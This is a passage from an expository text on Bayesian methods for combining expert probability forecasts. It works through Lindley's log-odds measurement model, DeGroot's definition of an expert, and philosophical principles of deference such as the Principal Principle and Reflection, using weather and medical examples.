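The general rule protects her from this mistake only if she chooses the right likelihoods. Suppose she is calibrated, gives rain a credence of 0.8 on half of all days and 0.2 on the other half, and always tells the yes-man her number before he announces his. He then says 0.8 before 80 per cent of wet days and 20 per cent of dry ones. On that record he looks like a good forecaster, and his report of 0.8 has a likelihood ratio of 4. If she starts at 0.8, hears him say 0.8 and applies this ratio, her odds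 go from 4 to 16 and her credence rises to 0.94, even though she has learned nothing. But she already knows that her credence today is 0.8, and given that, he would say 0.8 whether or not it was going to rain, so the right likelihood ratio is 1. The likelihoods in the rule must be her probabilities for his report given everything she knows, including her own opinion and whether he has heard it.

### The expert problem and its neighbours

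At a conference in Valencia in 1983, in a survey published two years later, French divided the uses of expert opinion into three kinds. French and colleagues describe them as follows:

- In the expert problem, a decision maker asks people outside the decision for advice. She alone answers for the consequences, and the aim is for her to learn from them.
- In the group decision problem, the members of a group are their own experts and are jointly responsible for what they decide.
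- In the textbook problem, experts state their judgments for others to use in circumstances that nobody has yet defined. The reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change are an example.

The general rule is an answer to the expert problem, in which one person uses another's opinion to make her own decision. A woman deciding whether to take an umbrella can correct for a forecaster's habits without having to justify this to him. But if the two of them are running a fête together, they have to decide as a group. French and colleagues suggest that fairness would then entitle each member to vote according to their own beliefs, even if the others think those beliefs are badly calibrated. The group could imagine an impartial supra-Bayesian and agree to accept her conclusions, but they would still have to agree on her prior and likelihoods. French is sceptical of formulas for group decisions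 in general. He cites Arrow's theorem, which rules out any method of combining individual rankings that meets a few modest conditions, and prefers to focus on the process a group uses to reach its decision.

In the textbook problem there isn't yet a receiver, so there is no prior to update and no likelihoods to update it with. French expects later readers to use such reports to build their priors. He therefore wants the authors to publish each expert's judgments individually, along with calibration data and some account of who the experts are, so that a reader who later faces a specific decision could form her own view of the experts. Many real cases combine the textbook and expert problems. A radio weather forecast is a small textbook problem for the forecaster, who doesn't know who is listening, and an expert problem for each listener.

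Even for the expert problem, the rule had little practical success at first. Hartley and French (2021) recall that the Bayesian approach proved impractical and fell out of use, while averaging methods became more common. Hartley's *Bayesian modelling of dependence between experts* describes the work of the 1960s to 1980s as conceptual and "not intended for real use". The main obstacle was finding the likelihoods.

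The rule was more useful for testing other people's principles. One such principle is that two events everyone regards as independent should remain independent after the experts' opinions are combined. French objects that someone who follows this principle can never learn which experts are good. His example has two experts, but one is enough. Suppose the receiver gives a credence of 0.5 to rain in Leeds tomorrow and 0.5 to a certain horse winning in Kentucky, and she and a tipster agree that the two events are independent. The tipster always says either 0.8 or 0.2. She thinks he is equally likely to be good or useless. If he is good, he says 0.8 before 80 per cent of the events that happen and 20 per cent of those that don't. If he is useless, he says 0.8 half the time, whether or not the event happens.

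He gives each event a probability of 0.8, and her credence in each rises to 0.65. Then it rains in Leeds. The rain has no effect on the horse, but it is some evidence that the tipster is reliable, so her credence that the horse will win rises again, to 0.68. She could not have made this second update if she had still treated the two events as independent.

For everyday use, the receiver needs a way to get likelihoods for every number an expert might say without judging each one separately. French, Lindley and others did this by assuming that experts' reports follow a normal distribution. In Lindley's version, the receiver treats the expert as a measuring instrument whose readings are in log-odds.

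## Lindley's model: the expert as a measuring instrument

Lindley and colleagues propose treating a person who states probabilities as a fallible instrument for measuring uncertainty. The approach is similar to how a surveyor treats her measurements of a triangle's three angles. Her readings will rarely add up to exactly 180 degrees, but she assumes that the triangle has definite angles, that each reading is slightly off, and that she can work back from the readings to the angles.

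The comparison between an expert and a measuring instrument is imperfect. A surveyor can repeat a reading many times and average out the errors, but a forecaster who is asked the same question twice will remember his first answer. The person receiving his forecast can't find out how large his errors are by asking again, so she has to judge how large they are likely to be.

### Three distributions

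Lindley and colleagues place a third quantity between the weather and the number the expert states: the credence he would have if he were coherent. They call it his "true" probability, in quotation marks, meaning his considered opinion and not a true probability of rain. The number he states is his attempt to measure it.

The receiver, whom they call the investigator, then needs three distributions:

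- her own probability for the event;
- her distribution for the expert's coherent credence, supposing first that the event will happen and then that it won't;
- her distribution for the number he will state, given his coherent credence.

The second describes how well he judges the weather, and the third how well he puts his opinions into numbers. Suppose he says 0.67 and the next day is dry. He may have misjudged the weather and had a credence of 0.67, or had a credence of 0.5 and expressed it badly.

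The model also needs an assumption to link these distributions: given his coherent credence, the number he states does not depend on the weather. If his credence is 0.6, he is as likely to say 0.67 before a wet day as before a dry one, so what he knows about the weather reaches the receiver only through his credence. Scientists usually think about measurement error this way, and the assumption seems reasonable for slips and rounding. It would fail for a forecaster whose aching knee makes him state a higher probability before rain, although he gives the knee no weight in his considered opinion. The errors in his stated number would then be evidence of rain, and the receiver could skip the middle step and go back to the general rule.

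### What he thinks and what she should think

The investigator can use the three distributions to answer two questions. In what Lindley and colleagues call the internal approach, she tries to find out what the expert really thinks. In the external approach, she asks what she herself should think about the event.

The internal approach is useful when someone has given several probabilities that don't fit together. The investigator can be the same person in a more reflective mood. In one of their examples, a person gives a probability of 0.7 to a major energy crisis in the next decade. He also gives it 0.5 if effective new methods of using solar energy appear and 0.8 if they don't, and everyone agrees that the chance of such methods appearing is 0.5. The last three figures imply a probability of 0.65 for the crisis. If his errors are independent and equally large, the best estimate of his coherent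 credence is 0.67. The implied figure gets twice the weight of the direct one because it averages two judgments whose errors partly cancel. The estimate has a third of the variance of his original 0.7. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the estimate is still 0.67, but its variance is two-thirds of the original.

This method requires little knowledge of how well he judges energy crises. Lindley and colleagues consider the external approach harder because it depends on that kind of knowledge. For example, a patient may have a view about how likely she is to have appendicitis, but she has probably never considered what probability her doctor would give that diagnosis if it were correct, or if her pain had some other cause. Lindley and colleagues still call the external approach essential for some problems, such as forming one's own probability from the opinions of several experts.

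### The formula in log-odds

The model uses log-odds for two reasons. First, log-odds have no upper or lower limit, like a normal distribution, whereas probabilities stop at 0 and 1. Second, people's errors are more likely to be the same size across the whole scale when measured in log-odds. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds. Within two standard deviations, someone with a credence of 0.5 might say anything from 0.27 to 0.73, but someone with a credence of 0.95 would say something between 0.87 and 0.98.

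In the model, the log-odds of the expert's coherent credence are normally distributed, with mean m₁ on wet days and m₂ on dry days. The appraisal variance, which is the same for both distributions, measures how much his judgment varies among wet days or among dry days. His stated log-odds scatter without bias around his coherent log-odds, with a second variance called the measurement variance. The two kinds of error are independent, so their variances add up to a total variance v.

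Write x for the log-odds of his report. The receiver's likelihood ratio is the height of the wet-day curve at x divided by the height of the dry-day curve:

exp[−(x − m₁)²/2v] / exp[−(x − m₂)²/2v]

After she takes logarithms and multiplies out the squares, the terms in x² cancel. Adding what remains to her prior log-odds gives

new log-odds = prior log-odds − (m₁² − m₂²)/2v + (m₁ − m₂)x/v

The same formula is easier to read in this form:

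new log-odds = prior log-odds + [(m₁ − m₂)/v] × [x − (m₁ + m₂)/2]

The last bracket is the difference between his report and the midpoint of his average wet-day and dry-day log-odds. If he reports the midpoint, her log-odds don't change. Each unit of log-odds above it adds (m₁ − m₂)/v to hers, so his report changes her log-odds more if his wet-day and dry-day averages are far apart, and less if his reports vary widely around those averages.

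Once she has chosen a midpoint and a slope, she can use them for any number he might give. Lindley and colleagues concede that their method looks needlessly elaborate for a single problem, but they think its power shows when the same distributions can be used for a set of problems.

Forecasting researchers correct people's probabilities with a formula of the same form, multiplying the log-odds by one constant and adding another. According to *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* (2022), this "linear log odds" function is widely used. In Lindley's version, the added constant includes the receiver's prior, so two people with different priors should correct the same forecaster differently.

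### From 0.67 to 0.75

Lindley and colleagues work through a case in which the receiver starts with a probability of 0.5, the means are +1 and −1, the appraisal variance is 1 and the measurement variance is 0.25. These values describe a moderately good forecaster, whose coherent credence will usually be between 0.27 and 0.95 before a wet day and between 0.05 and 0.73 before a dry day.

The total variance is 1.25, the midpoint is 0 and the slope is 2/1.25, or 1.6. Her prior log-odds are also 0, so her new log-odds are 1.6 times his. If he says 0.67, his log-odds are 0.7 and hers become 1.12, which is a credence of 0.75. If he says 0.82, his log-odds are 1.5 and hers become 2.4, which is a credence of 0.92.

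Her probability of a wet day ends up higher than his because his reported log-odds of 0.7 are only 0.3 below his average for wet days but 1.7 above his average for dry ones. His report is therefore about three times as probable before a wet day as before a dry one, so her odds go from 1 to about 3.

The internal approach gives a different answer for the same reports. To estimate his coherent log-odds, the investigator gives a weight of 0.8 to what he said, because the appraisal variance is 80 per cent of the total. The other 0.2 goes to what she would have expected of him, which is +1 if the day will be wet and −1 if it will be dry. After he says 0.67, she thinks those two cases have probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, so her estimate is

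0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.66

By coincidence, log-odds of 0.66 are also a probability of 0.66.

| He says | Estimate of his coherent credence (internal) | Her credence in rain (external) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.92 |

The internal estimates are slightly less extreme than his reports, because a high reading is probably high partly by mistake. The external figures are more extreme than his reports, because he is timid. If the receiver could see his coherent credence directly, there would be no measurement variance and the slope would be 2 instead of 1.6. Her probability would then be 0.80 when his coherent credence was 0.67. Because she sees only his report, she allows for measurement error, and a report of 0.67 gives her a probability of 0.75.

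He is timid in this example because of the numbers Lindley and colleagues chose for illustration. Different numbers could have made him overconfident, and the example doesn't show that real forecasters are timid. In general, knowing what he thinks settles what she should think only if she would have been willing to take his coherent credence as her own.

In a more extreme example of theirs, a meteorologist always says 0.6 before wet days and 0.4 before dry ones, with no variance of either kind. When he says 0.6, his coherent credence is 0.6, but the receiver can be sure of rain.

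The two approaches also differ when the expert contradicts himself. Suppose he gives 0.6 to rain and 0.3 to a dry day. These add up to only 0.9, and the second figure implies 0.7 for rain. Lindley and colleagues average 0.6 and 0.7 in log-odds and estimate his coherent credence at 0.65. With the same means and appraisal variance as before and a measurement error of 0.2 (as a standard deviation), the receiver's own credence should be 0.77, and she doesn't have to ask him to correct his figures first.

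### Different priors and lopsided experts

If the receiver had started at 0.2, her prior log-odds would have been −1.39. A report of 0.67 would still add 1.12, bringing her to −0.27, a credence of about 0.43. This is almost exactly the average of 0.2 and 0.67, but the match is a coincidence. If the expert reported 0.82 instead, the formula would give her a credence of 0.73, while the average of 0.2 and 0.82 is 0.51.

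The estimate of his coherent credence falls only slightly, from 0.66 to 0.63, when she starts at 0.2 instead of 0.5. It falls because she now thinks tomorrow is more likely to be dry, and he tends to have lower credences before dry days.

The means need not be equally far from zero. Lindley and colleagues suggest that doctors may find it easier to recognize appendicitis than other causes of abdominal pain. Suppose a doctor's average log-odds are 1.5 for patients who have appendicitis and −0.5 for those who don't, with a total variance of 1.25. The slope is again 1.6, but the midpoint is now at log-odds of 0.5, a probability of 0.62. A patient who starts with a probability of 0.5 and hears the doctor say 0.5 should lower hers to 0.31, because the doctor would probably have been more confident if the patient had appendicitis. If the doctor says 0.67, she should rise only to 0.58, whereas the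 receiver in the rain case rose to 0.75 on the same report.

### When the formula returns the expert's own number

For her new credence to equal his report whatever he says, the slope must be 1 and the constants must cancel. This gives two conditions:

(m₁ − m₂)/v = 1

prior log-odds = (m₁ + m₂)/2

The first condition requires the gap between his two averages to equal the total variance. Lindley and colleagues know of no simple interpretation of it. With means of +1 and −1, the total variance must be 2, so a forecaster would meet the condition if his measurement variance were 1 instead of 0.25. The second condition requires her prior to match the midpoint of his reports, as it does when she starts at 0.5 and he is equally good on wet and dry days.

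| Total variance | Slope | Her credence after he says 0.67 | After he says 0.82 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 1.6 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.68 |

All three rows use a prior of 0.5 and describe forecasters with the same average reports but different amounts of scatter. Her probability should be more extreme than the first forecaster's, equal to the second's and less extreme than the third's. In this model, then, she should take an expert's number unchanged only when the figures happen to work out that way.

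It also depends on her starting probability. If she had started at 0.2, a report of 0.67 from the second forecaster would have taken her to about a third. His habits before wet and dry days are the same in both cases. Where half the days are wet, it rains on two thirds of the days when he says 0.67, so he is calibrated, but where a fifth of the days are wet, it rains on only a third of the days when he says it. *Calibration and the Expert Problem* goes further and suggests that nobody can usefully define calibration or refinement without reference to a particular decision maker.

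### Objections

The model allows the expert to be incoherent but assumes that the receiver is coherent. Lindley and colleagues themselves raise the objection that if people are fallible, the receiver should be too. They answer that someone has to be coherent at some point, or the receiver would need another investigator to correct her distributions, and then another after that. They think it reasonable to suppose that a fallible person can find and repair her own inconsistencies when she is more reflective and perhaps has a pencil and paper. This defends the model as an ideal, but a real receiver may still make mistakes with the three distributions, which are harder to judge than the probability of rain.

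Lindley and colleagues regard this difficulty as the main practical obstacle. They chose normal distributions and equal variances largely to reduce the number of judgments the receiver has to make, and they admit that nobody had yet shown that people could supply even these for a serious problem. Later the same year, two of them wrote in *Reconciling Incoherent Judgments (RIJ)* (Brown and Lindley 1978) that the Bayesian method needs no new concepts but is awkward to carry out, and that the second-order judgments may themselves be incoherent. They consider an alternative in which a person estimates how far each of his numbers would shift if he thought about it longer, and then changes the least stable ones most. This is meant to help him make his own opinions coherent, but the receiver would still have to decide how much they tell her about the rain.

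Nau (1981), in *Coherent Assessment of Subjective Probability*, calls the work of Lindley, Tversky and Brown seminal but repeats the complaint about the distributions and adds that the calculations are complex. Because the laws of probability involve multiplication as well as addition, the coherent sets of numbers can form a region so curved that the average of several coherent sets falls outside it and is incoherent. Nau prefers to search for a coherent distribution as close as possible to all the stated numbers, using linear programming, a standard technique for finding the best solution under a list of constraints.

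Nau tries this on the probabilities that one of the three researchers gave for another's cause of death. These were 0.33 for heart failure, 0.27 for cancer, 0.23 for other diseases and 0.12 for unnatural causes. The researcher also gave three figures that assumed a natural death. Nau's method changes the first four to 0.34, 0.28, 0.24 and 0.13, which add up to 1 before rounding. This is simpler than the Bayesian calculation, and for some problems it gives the same answer. But it is an alternative only to the internal approach. A single report of 0.67 is already coherent, so Nau's method would not change it or tell the receiver whether to move to 0.75.

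Simon French raised a different objection with Lindley and colleagues in 1977. The receiver's opinion of the expert might depend on her own view of the event. If the two of them have usually agreed in the past, she may expect his credence to be near hers, whatever the weather turns out to be. The model seems to leave this out, because its means and variances are the same whether her initial probability is 0.2 or 0.9.

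Lindley and colleagues reply that the model already includes some agreement. In their example, a receiver who gives rain a probability of 0.9 expects the expert's log-odds to be +0.8 on average, and one who gives it 0.1 expects −0.8. The receiver expects the expert to agree with her because she thinks that she is probably right and that he is good at his job. The model can't represent a tendency to agree even when both are wrong, as they might be if they had looked at the same misleading radar picture. Lindley and colleagues call French's idea interesting and suspect that the explanation lies in data both people share, which their model doesn't describe.

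The choice of normal curves also matters. The x² terms cancel only because the variance is the same for wet and dry days. Lindley and colleagues thought that allowing different variances would complicate the algebra and add little insight. But suppose the variance of his reports is 1 before wet days and 2 before dry ones, with means of +1 and −1 as before. Then a report of about 0.95 is the strongest evidence of rain he can give. If he says 0.999, her credence in rain should fall, because he makes such extreme reports mostly before dry days, when his judgment is more erratic.

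With equal variances, extreme reports have the opposite effect. If the forecaster in the main example says 0.999, his log-odds are 6.9 and the receiver's become 11, or odds of about 63,000 to one. She reaches this near-certainty by comparing the probabilities of two events she thought almost impossible, since his log-odds are more than five standard deviations above his wet-day average and about seven above his dry-day average. Few people know a forecaster well enough to rely on such a comparison, and it would be more sensible to consider whether he had misspoken.

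### Means, standard deviations and heavier tails

Lindley (1983), in *Reconciliation of Probability Distributions*, considers the related problem of combining people's opinions about an uncertain quantity rather than a yes-or-no event. Each person states a mean and a standard deviation. The usual way to combine these opinions is least squares, which relies on normal distributions. Lindley recommends t-distributions instead, which are also bell-shaped but have heavier tails, so they leave more room for large errors.

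Suppose the receiver expects tomorrow's noon temperature to be 10 degrees, with a standard deviation of 4, and a forecaster says 16, with a standard deviation of 2. If she treats his mean as a measurement with normal error, accepts the standard deviation he states, and assumes his error is independent of hers, she weights each mean by one over the square of its standard deviation. His mean then counts four times as much as hers, and her updated mean is 14.8 degrees.

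Suppose he says 40 degrees, again with a standard deviation of 2, perhaps because he is thinking in Fahrenheit. With the same weights, her new estimate is 34. This is six of her standard deviations above her original estimate and three of his below the figure he gave, so neither of them would have thought it plausible. With normal distributions, she compromises in the same proportion however far apart their estimates are. If she instead gives his error a t-distribution with the same scale and fairly heavy tails (five degrees of freedom), she concludes that he has probably made a mistake and mostly ignores him, ending up at about 14.

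The 1983 paper also aims to clarify what the stated standard deviations contribute. The expert's standard deviation is part of his report, so the receiver can correct it as she would correct his mean. If she thinks he is overconfident and doubles his 2 to 4, his 16 degrees get only as much weight as her 10, and she arrives at 13. If she isn't sure how much to widen it, she can average over the possibilities. Averaging normal curves of different widths produces a curve with heavier tails, and for one standard choice of weights the result is exactly a t-distribution. A receiver who doubts the expert's standard deviation therefore has a good reason to use a t-distribution.

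She can do the same with probabilities. If she models the forecaster's log-odds in the rain case as t-distributed with five degrees of freedom, with the same means and scale as before, his 0.67 still moves her from 0.5 to 0.75. His 0.82 moves her to 0.88 instead of 0.92. His 0.999 moves her only to 0.82, because a number so far from anything she expected of him suggests that the instrument has gone wrong.

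Forty years after Lindley's paper, Wilson, Farrow and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events*, list his method among the early ones that define the likelihood of experts' statements directly. They say such methods are still neglected in practice because there is no suitable procedure for collecting the experts' opinions and because some recent versions require experts to answer extra questions so that the receiver can judge their accuracy. Their model brings Bayesian reconciliation to the Delphi method, in which experts see each other's anonymous answers and reasons and then revise their own. One of their examples is a one-off event, the failure of a pump at a water pumping station during a flash flood.

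## When to adopt the expert's probability as your own

The simplest response to a forecast of 0.67 is to adopt 0.67 as one's own probability. In Lindley's model, this is right only if the slope is 1 and the receiver's prior matches the midpoint of the forecaster's usual reports. But someone can have good reason to adopt another person's probability without using a model based on normal distributions.

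A receiver adopts an expert's probability for A if

P(A | the expert says q) = q, for every q he might say

where P is her own credence before he speaks. The condition describes her opinion of him, so she either meets it or fails to meet it before she hears a word. It also asks for more than landing on his number once. A woman who would go to 0.67 if he said 0.67, but to 0.9 if he said 0.8, doesn't adopt his probabilities.

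### The likelihoods that adoption needs

Adopting can look like an alternative to conditioning, because the receiver does no arithmetic and seems to discard her prior. In fact, if she meets the condition above and conditions on his report, she arrives at his number. Suppose her prior for A is p, and she gives probability P(q) to his saying q. Then Bayes' theorem fixes her likelihoods:

P(q | A) = q × P(q) / p

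P(q | not A) = (1−q) × P(q) / (1−p)

The likelihood ratio is therefore the odds of q divided by the odds of p, so multiplying her odds by it gives his.

Suppose she gives rain a probability of 0.4 and expects the forecaster to say 0.2 with probability 1/2, 0.5 with probability 1/3 and 0.8 with probability 1/6. If she adopts his numbers, she must have these likelihoods:

| He says | Probability if wet | Probability if dry | Likelihood ratio | Her new credence |
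|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.667 | 0.375 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.417 | 0.278 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.333 | 0.056 | 6 | 0.8 |

When the gloomy forecaster in the earlier example said 0.8, the likelihood ratio was 4, which moved her probability from 0.4 to 0.73. Adopting his 0.8 would have meant treating the ratio as 6. Adopting a report and treating it as evidence give different answers only when, as here, her likelihood ratio differs from the one adoption implies.

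Her prior still matters, because it helps determine the ratio. A neighbour who starts at 0.1 and uses the likelihoods in the table would move only to 0.4 if the forecaster said 0.8. To adopt 0.8 as his own probability, he would need a likelihood ratio of 36.

The condition also requires her prior to equal the expected value of his report, since a coherent plan to adopt his number can't change her credence on average. In the table that expected value is 0.2/2 + 0.5/3 + 0.8/6, or 0.4, whereas for the gloomy forecaster it was 0.57.

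Passing this test doesn't show that she should adopt his number. A man who tosses a coin to choose between reporting 0.2 and 0.6 has an expected report of 0.4, but his reports give her no information about the event.

### DeGroot's definition of an expert

DeGroot (1987) observes in *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion* that most papers on expert opinion never define who counts as an expert, and he admits to the same omission. The loosest definition would cover any person or computer system that offers a prediction. DeGroot chooses the opposite extreme and defines an expert as someone whose prediction you will adopt as your own probability without modification.

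Under this definition, a forecaster who is an expert for one receiver may not be one for another. DeGroot had earlier called such a forecaster "well calibrated", and the 1987 paper keeps the phrase while acknowledging that the new definition makes it redundant. Calibration in this sense is the receiver's opinion of the forecaster, so his record matters only if it changes her opinion.

According to DeGroot, you are justified in adopting an expert's probability as your own if you believe that he has all of your relevant information, and possibly more, and that he processes it as you would if you had his information and the proper technical training.

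An example shows why these are enough. Suppose the forecaster knows everything the receiver knows about the weather and has also seen a radar picture. She thinks the picture could show a broad band of rain, a narrow band heading straight for the town, scattered showers or clear sky. If she could see it and read it properly, she would give rain a probability of 0.8 for either kind of band, 0.5 for showers and 0.2 for clear sky. She believes he would do the same. When he says 0.8, she can't tell which band he saw, but she would be at 0.8 in either case, so 0.8 is where she should be. With any number of pictures,

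P(A | q) = Σ P(picture | q) × P(A | picture) = Σ P(picture | q) × q = q

because the sum includes only pictures that would lead him to say q.

DeGroot suggests telling the expert everything relevant you know, to make sure that he has all your information. The second belief is harder to secure. A patient can't check how a surgeon reads a scan, although she may think that she would read it the same way after ten years of surgical training. If she suspects that the training teaches surgeons to overdiagnose appendicitis, she has a reason not to adopt the surgeon's probability, even though the surgeon knows far more than she does. She could also hold both beliefs and be wrong about the surgeon, but adopting the probability would still be coherent.

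The definition suits a receiver with one adviser and causes difficulties when a second one speaks, since she usually can't adopt both numbers.

### Why adopted experts differ in value

Once the receiver has decided that she would adopt an expert's probability, the only question left is which number he will state. DeGroot therefore describes each such expert by the receiver's probability distribution for his report. These distributions all have her prior as their mean, but their spreads can differ greatly.

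The perfect forecaster says only 0 or 1 and is always right. If her prior for rain is 0.4, she must give a probability of 0.4 to his saying 1. The useless forecaster always states her own prior back to her, which is her position if she acts as her own expert. Between these extremes, the best experts are the ones whose predictions she is most uncertain about. If she can already guess what someone will say, she gains little by asking. (This applies only to people whose numbers she would adopt. The man with the coin is hard to predict too.)

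DeGroot makes this precise with refinement, the relation in which random alterations to one expert's forecasts could reproduce the pattern of another's. An equivalent condition runs in the opposite direction: the more refined expert's forecasts have the pattern that the other's would have after a further piece of news, which moves each number up or down but leaves it unchanged on average. It is also equivalent to

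Σ g(x) P₁(x) ≥ Σ g(x) P₂(x), for every convex function g

where P₁ and P₂ are her distributions for the two experts' reports, and a convex function is one whose graph never bends downwards. The best payoff that someone can expect from a decision is a convex function of her credence, because she can switch options as her credence changes. So she would rather hear the more refined of the two experts, whatever she has to decide.

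Often neither expert is more refined than the other. Suppose again that she is organising a fête, that rain would cost her £100 if she held it outdoors, and that her prior for rain is 0.4. The table shows how much she should pay to hear each of four experts before deciding whether to hire a hall, first if the hall costs £30 and then if it costs £90.

| What he says | Expected Brier penalty | Worth if the hall costs £30 | Worth if the hall costs £90 |
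|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 every time | 0.24 | £0 | £0 |
| 0.1 or 0.7, equally often | 0.15 | £10 | £0 |
| 0.25 four times in five, otherwise 1 | 0.15 | £4 | £2 |
| 0 three times in five, otherwise 1 | 0 | £18 | £4 |

If the hall is cheap, she should prefer the second expert to the third, because when he gives rain a probability of 0.1, she has good reason to risk staying outdoors. If the hall is expensive, she should book it only when rain is almost certain, and the second expert is never that sure of rain.

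DeGroot shows that any strictly proper scoring rule, meaning one that, like the Brier score, rewards honesty, gives a complete ranking that respects refinement. When an expert whose number she adopts says q, his expected Brier penalty is q(1−q). Averaged over his reports, this is p(1−p) minus their variance, so the expert whose reports vary most ranks highest. The two middle experts in the table tie because both have a variance of 0.09. The logarithmic score, which penalizes a forecaster by the negative logarithm of the probability he gave to what happened, ranks the third slightly ahead of the second, with average penalties of 0.450 and 0.468. A receiver with a particular decision to make doesn't need these rankings, since she can work out what each expert is worth to her.

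### Chances, future selves and other experts

Philosophers reached the same condition by a different route. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, Haim Gaifman introduced the term "expert probability" in 1988 for an assignment that someone would adopt merely on learning it. Bas van Fraassen's version restricts the condition to a family of propositions. A function q is an expert function for me concerning that family if P(A | q(A) = x) = x for every A in it. The restriction makes the idea more realistic, because someone might adopt a forecaster's probabilities about tomorrow's weather but not about unrelated subjects.

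Under this definition, the expert need not be a person. In *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, the philosopher David Lewis applies the definition to chance, the objective probability of a single event, such as the decay of a particular atom. De Finetti would not have used it this way, since he denied that such probabilities exist. Lewis also called himself a subjectivist, but he thought that science needs both chance and credence.

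Lewis begins with a questionnaire about a coin that someone will toss at noon. If you are sure that it has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads, you should give heads a credence of 0.5. Suppose you then learn that the coin has landed heads in 86 of 100 earlier tosses. If you are still sure that the chance this time is 50 per cent, your credence should remain 0.5, because the earlier tosses are evidence about this toss only through what they indicate about its chance. If you are unsure of the chance, you should average the possible chances, weighting each by your credence in it. Someone with a credence of 0.27 that the chance is 50 per cent, 0.22 that it is 35 per cent and 0.51 that it is 80 per cent should have a credence of 0.62 in heads.

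Lewis generalized these answers in the Principal Principle:

C(A | X and E) = x

Here C is any reasonable credence function for someone at the very start of inquiry, X is the proposition that the chance of A at a given time is x, and E is any other evidence that is "admissible" at that time. Admissible evidence affects a person's credence in an outcome only through her credence about its chance. In another of Lewis's questions, it is afternoon and a fairly reliable witness has told you that the coin landed heads. You remain sure that the chance just before noon was 50 per cent, but your credence in heads should be close to 1. The witness's report is inadmissible because it changes your credence in heads without changing your credence about the chance. Lewis offered no definition of admissibility, though he thought that information about the past was generally admissible.

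In van Fraassen's principle of Reflection, the expert is one's own future self. A person's credence in A today, on the supposition that her credence in A tomorrow will be x, should be x. If she forgets nothing overnight and updates by conditioning, her future self meets both of DeGroot's requirements, because she will have at least her present information and will process it as she would now. Replacing the pictures in the radar calculation with whatever she might learn by tomorrow then shows that she should satisfy Reflection.

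A person has no reason to adopt her future probability now if she expects her judgment to fail by then. Van Fraassen (1995) notes that critics' examples mostly resembled the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that he would lose his judgment when he heard the Sirens. In a milder case, a woman planning a picnic might know that after three glasses of wine she will be 0.95 confident of a dry day, whatever the sky looks like. She shouldn't be 0.95 confident now on that basis, because she doesn't think her later opinion will come from evidence about the weather.

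The encyclopedia adds that the truth would override any of these experts. If you knew A was true, you should give it a credence of 1, whatever probability a forecaster, your future self or the chances gave it. The encyclopedia also calls it strange that philosophers have worried about inadmissible evidence only in connection with chance. The same worry applies to the forecaster, and DeGroot's first requirement is one way to deal with it.

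### When the receiver knows something the expert does not

Suppose a doctor examines a patient's abdomen and gives appendicitis a probability of 0.6. The patient knows that a surgeon removed her appendix when she was nine, but the doctor has not asked. She would be foolish to adopt the 0.6, however good the doctor is. She can still defer to the doctor's judgment by adopting the probability the doctor would give to appendicitis in a patient with no appendix, which is zero.

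The philosopher Ned Hall's *Two mistakes about credence and chance* (2004) is the usual source for a distinction that explains this case, between what he calls database experts and analyst experts. Database experts deserve deference because they know more, and analyst experts because they are better at judging what a given body of evidence supports. A good weather forecaster is usually both, but a person can be one without being the other. A witness who saw the coin land is a database expert but may be poor at judging evidence. A statistician who has never met the patient may be an excellent analyst of her symptoms.

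A receiver can adopt a database expert's number as it stands if he knows everything that she does. With an analyst she needs a conditional version of the rule:

P(A | E, and the expert's probability for A given E is x) = x

where E is the receiver's own evidence. She takes over the analyst's view of what E supports, so it doesn't matter whether the analyst knew E already.

This can make a considerable difference in the rain case. Suppose the forecaster says 0.67, and the receiver's sister has phoned to say it is pouring in the next town upwind. The forecaster doesn't know about the downpour, but he thinks such a downpour is three times as probable before a wet day here as before a dry one. His probability of 0.67 corresponds to odds of about 2, so his odds of rain given the downpour are 2 × 3, or 6. The receiver should therefore adopt 0.86, because 0.67 doesn't take her sister's call into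 account.

A second forecaster might also say 0.67 but regard rain in that town as irrelevant, because a range of hills separates it from this one. If she defers to him as an analyst, she should stay at 0.67. Both men report the same number, so she can't tell from it alone what to do with her own evidence. She has to ask each man what his probability would be given that evidence, or judge how he would answer.

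The conditional rule also handles Lewis's afternoon coin. At noon the chance of heads was 0.5, but the chance of heads given that a fairly reliable witness would report heads was much higher, and we should adopt this conditional chance. We then don't need to sort evidence into admissible and inadmissible, at least where the conditional chances exist.

### Experts who are unsure of themselves

It can be impossible to adopt an expert's probabilities if he is unsure whether he is the expert, even when he has excellent judgment and all the receiver's evidence. Lewis found this problem when treating chance as the expert. On some theories, chances depend on the whole pattern of events in the world's history, including future events. As a crude example, suppose a coin will only ever be tossed four times, and its chance of heads is simply the share of those tosses that land heads. If the chance is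 1/2, four heads have a chance of 1/16. But four heads would make the chance of heads 1, so someone who learns that it is 1/2 can rule out four heads and should give them a credence of 0 rather than 1/16.

The philosopher Jenann Ismael recounts in *Raid Dissolving the Big Bad Bug* that Lewis despaired of a solution until work by Michael Thau and Hall persuaded him, by 1994, that a small adjustment to the meaning of "chance" would solve the problem. The resulting principle again applies conditional deference. The receiver adopts 0, the chance of four heads given that the chance of heads is 1/2. Ismael thinks the adjustment is unnecessary, because a person can use information about chances to guide her credences without conditioning on the whole theory of chance she is using.

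Human experts raise the same difficulty. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, call an expert modest if he is less than certain that his opinions are the ones that deserve deference. Their examples are purely numerical, but the following story fits them. Suppose a receiver wants to defer to the better judge of two forecasters, Ann and Ben, and thinks each is equally likely to be the better one. If Ann is the better judge, she gives a probability of 0.9 that she is. If Ben is, he gives a probability of 0.8 that he is and 0.2 that Ann is. The receiver then learns that the better judge gives a probability of 0.9 that Ann is the better judge. Only Ann would give that probability, so the receiver should be certain that Ann is the better judge. The receiver therefore can't adopt the 0.9 as her own probability, even though the better judge, whoever it is, is closer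 to the truth than the receiver's initial 0.5.

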